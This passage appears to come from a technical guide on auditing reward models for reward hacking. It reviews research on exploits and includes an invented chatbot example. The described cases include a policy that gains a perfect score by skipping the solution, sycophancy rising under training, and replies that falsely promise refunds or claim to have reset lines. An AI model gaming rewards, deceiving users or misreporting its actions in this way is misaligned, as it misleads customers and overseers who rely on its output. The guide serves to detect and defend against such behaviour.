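The original reward fails at once. The revised one works well up to n = 64, and the fall from 84 to 80 could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points. However, the winning replies show that the decline is real. At n = 256, 31 of the 300 promise a refund that the provider doesn't offer, compared with 3 at n = 1. The preference model evidently gives higher scores to replies that promise refunds, so the developers add a check for unauthorized promises.

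They could also decide not to train against the reward and only use it for best-of-16, where it did well. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* similarly describes a scoring function's weaknesses as serious but fairly contained when researchers only rank finished molecules with it, and more dangerous when a generator optimizes for it.

If the judge is a language model, developers need to test it too. *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for biases in such judges, using questions with objectively correct answers so that errors are clear. It also randomly swaps the order of the answers so that a preference for the first or second position doesn't distort the results.

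### Wrong numbers in translations

Selection can expose errors that simpler tests miss. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, demonstrated this with two versions of COMET and about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German. For each sentence, a translation model wrote 100 candidates. The researchers then selected the candidate h with the highest average score when each of the other candidates served as the reference:

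average over the other candidates h′ of metric(source, h, h′)

This differs from ordinary best-of-n because the score depends on the whole group, but it also favours whatever the metric overrates.

When the researchers compared COMET's choices with those of chrF++, an older metric that counts matching characters and words, they noticed wrong numbers and names in COMET's. One said a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. The researchers then counted genuine errors among all the numbers in the sources and translations. The error rate was 4.4 per cent with BLEU and 4.6 per cent with chrF++, but 7.2 per cent with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 per cent with the 2021 version.

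A second experiment explained why. The researchers changed one character in a good translation and measured how much its average score from the 2020 version of COMET fell. COMET correctly scored the two controls, a copy of the source sentence and an unrelated sentence, much lower. But changes to numbers lowered the score by only 0.037 on average, compared with 0.232 for similar changes to ordinary nouns. The difference remained when the researchers used human translations as references, so the unusual selection method wasn't the only cause.

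An earlier contest had tested COMET on pairs in which one translation had a swapped number, and COMET mostly scored the correct one higher. This is consistent with COMET's low sensitivity to numbers, because the number was the only difference in each pair and even a tiny penalty decided the result. Among 100 candidates with many differences, a wrong number lowers the score so little that slightly better wording can outweigh it. Functional tests with minimal pairs can therefore give false reassurance unless developers also compare the size of each penalty with the penalties for less serious faults.

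Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 altered translations that they gave lower ratings. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. They studied only one language pair and one family of metrics, and the versions they tested are now old.

### Control classifiers for molecules

Developers can also compare the reward with scores from similar classifiers that they don't optimize against. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) did this to separate real gains from the quirks of one classifier. They worked on drug design, where a program searches for molecules that a classifier predicts will act on a chosen protein.

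Renz and colleagues split each dataset into two halves and trained three classifiers of the same type. The search optimized against the first, and the other two served as controls. The second learned from the same half as the first but started from a different random seed, and the third learned from the other half. If the first classifier's score rises and the second's doesn't, the search may be exploiting a quirk of the first model. If only the third's score lags behind, the quirk probably comes from the data. In their experiments, the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell, so they recommended stopping the search when those scores no longer rise.

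Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* and reached a different conclusion. They first scored molecules that none of the classifiers had been trained on and that no search had optimized. The classifiers' scores already differed by about 0.3 for the molecules that the first classifier scored highest. On one dataset, molecules that the first classifier scored between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from the third classifier. Each dataset had fewer than 850 molecules, so classifiers with similar overall accuracy could still give high scores to different molecules.

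A control score therefore needs a baseline. In simplified form, the baseline used by Langevin and colleagues is

expected control score = Σ (share of current outputs in each reward band) × (average control score in that band before optimization)

The control scores stayed within the range this calculation allowed, so the original experiment couldn't show that the search had exploited anything. When the researchers built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, the gap almost disappeared.

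The same calculation helps explain the provider's results. With the toxicity reward alone, almost every best-of-256 winner falls in the lowest toxicity band, where 41 per cent of replies were useful before any selection. Of the winners, 33 per cent were useful. Most of the fall from 72 per cent could therefore have been predicted from the labelled sample, and only the last eight points might come from rarer bad replies.

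Agreement between classifiers doesn't guarantee quality. In the tasks where all three agreed, the search still produced molecules that no chemist would consider as drugs, some with long chains of sulphur bonds. A good control is also harder to obtain for someone who borrows a text classifier, because splitting the training data requires access to it, and a second downloaded classifier may have learned from the same labels.

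### Searching for failures on purpose

Best-of-n finds only exploits that the starting model already produces. Several recent methods search for other exploits by training a separate model to fool the reward model.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacker to write answers that one reward model, R₁, scores highly and another, R₂, scores poorly. Its reward is

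R₁ − λ × R₂ if R₁ is above the starting model's average for that prompt
R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough that the second case is always worse, so the attacker must first satisfy R₁ and then look for answers that R₂ rejects. The method succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

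Training against the reward for too long produced such answers much less often than a dedicated attacker did. In a test with 128 prompts and a larger reward model as the standard of quality, a policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced successful attacks 7.6 per cent of the time on test prompts, while the attacker always succeeded. A long pilot run without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

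In the experiment, disagreement between two scorers had almost no correlation with quality on the starting model's ordinary answers (−0.05). On the attacker's answers, where the scorers disagreed more, the correlation was −0.70. Small disagreements are mostly noise, but the outputs on which the scorers disagree most are worth reading.

Searching for outputs on which two scorers disagree can't find a mistake that both make. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, encountered this problem with sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. Retraining the reward model on examples from Bukharin and colleagues' method reduced it to 47.6 per cent. Beigi and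 colleagues' method trains a detector to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations and lowers the reward when the detector flags one. This reduced the rate to 36.4 per cent. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that two reward models share when they learn from the same data. Their method needs access to the reward model's weights, so it can't be used with hosted classifiers.

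In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang search for a reward model's errors without using a second scorer. They train a language model to prefer bad answers. At each step, it proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that best combines a high reward with fluent text. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. They use the reverse procedure to find good answers with low scores. Neither search requires guessing the classifier's weaknesses in advance. They found that switching languages could fool reward models built on Qwen but not those built on Mistral.

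A simple version would suit the provider. The developers instruct a language model to write condescending replies and keep those that the toxicity classifier scores lowest. In the invented case, 170 of 200 such replies score below 0.05, including "As I'm sure even you can see, the cable is unplugged." The capped reward treats all 170 as perfectly polite.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of existing answers, then filtered them by testing edited versions of the answers. This left six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Developers can turn each bias into a functional test or a measure to track during training.

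### Why a failed search is not enough

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of test on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They edited solutions, searched for token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions, and trained a small policy with reinforcement learning.

The search easily exploited Skywork-1.5B. A string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the model's average score for flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The same search failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose average score on new problems fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

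Both models failed under reinforcement learning. With the Qwen model as the reward, the policy earned a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward was the lowest score of any step, so a response that attempted no solution had no wrong step to lower it. The search had missed this failure because it could only add tokens to existing solutions, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. Removing the question from the input, one of the simplest edits, had hinted at the problem because it lowered this model's score by only 0.07 on average.

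### A short pilot run

A pilot uses the planned reward, training method and β for a small fraction of the planned steps. Developers should write down in advance what would make them stop, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away other changes. At regular intervals they measure:

- the length of the outputs;
- repetition, such as the share of repeated three-token sequences;
- the share of outputs in the wrong language;
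- refusals of harmless requests;
- the held-out judge's score.

A change in one of these is a reason to read the outputs, but it may be harmless. In one of Beigi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens, yet GPT-4o still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's answers 56 per cent of the time.

The outputs that gained the most reward during training deserve the closest reading. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found that exploits were especially common among outputs whose reward increased after reinforcement learning. Some policies had learned to use one fixed template for every input.

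Tiwari and colleagues offer another useful test, which is to paraphrase the trained policy's outputs and score them again. With Skywork-1.5B, training raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and paraphrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43 per cent

The rest of the gain may not have been real, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4 per cent. Paraphrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores a larger Skywork model gave them, so a paraphrase test before training may not predict this result.

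The provider runs its pilot for 400 steps, with these invented results.

| Measure | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Judged useful | 72% | 81% | 85% |
| Median length in words | 85 | 83 | 52 |
| Repeated three-token sequences | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Wrong language | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Everything looks good except the sudden drop in length. The developers read the shorter replies and find that a third of them claim to have reset the customer's line, which the chatbot cannot do. Support staff had judged these replies useful because they saw only the conversation. The developers stop the project until they can check such claims against the provider's records. The held-out judge was independent of the reward but had the same blind spot, and no number of extra labels based only on the conversation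 would have revealed it.

### Exploits too rare for a pilot to find

Suppose the chatbot has another exploit, a reply that it writes once in a million times, and that training doubles the odds of this reply every 50 steps. The 76,800 replies in the provider's best-of-n test have a 7 per cent chance of including the exploit. At the end of the 400-step pilot, it makes up about one reply in 4,000, so a sample of 300 replies also has a 7 per cent chance of including it. By step 1,000, it makes up about half of all replies.

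A clean pilot can't guarantee that a longer run will be clean. Developers have to keep taking the same measurements during the full run and save copies of the policy, so that they can return to one from before the trouble started. If the checks are widely spaced, a rare exploit can go from undetected to dominant between two of them.

The audit's results also apply only to the classifier and policy tested together. A more capable policy may produce exploits that the audited one never did, and even a policy of similar size may behave differently, as when the same translation reward improved LLaMA and ruined NLLB. Changing the starting model, the prompts or β means repeating at least the best-of-n test and the pilot. The provider can reuse its functional tests and its list of worthless replies, which take little effort to run again.
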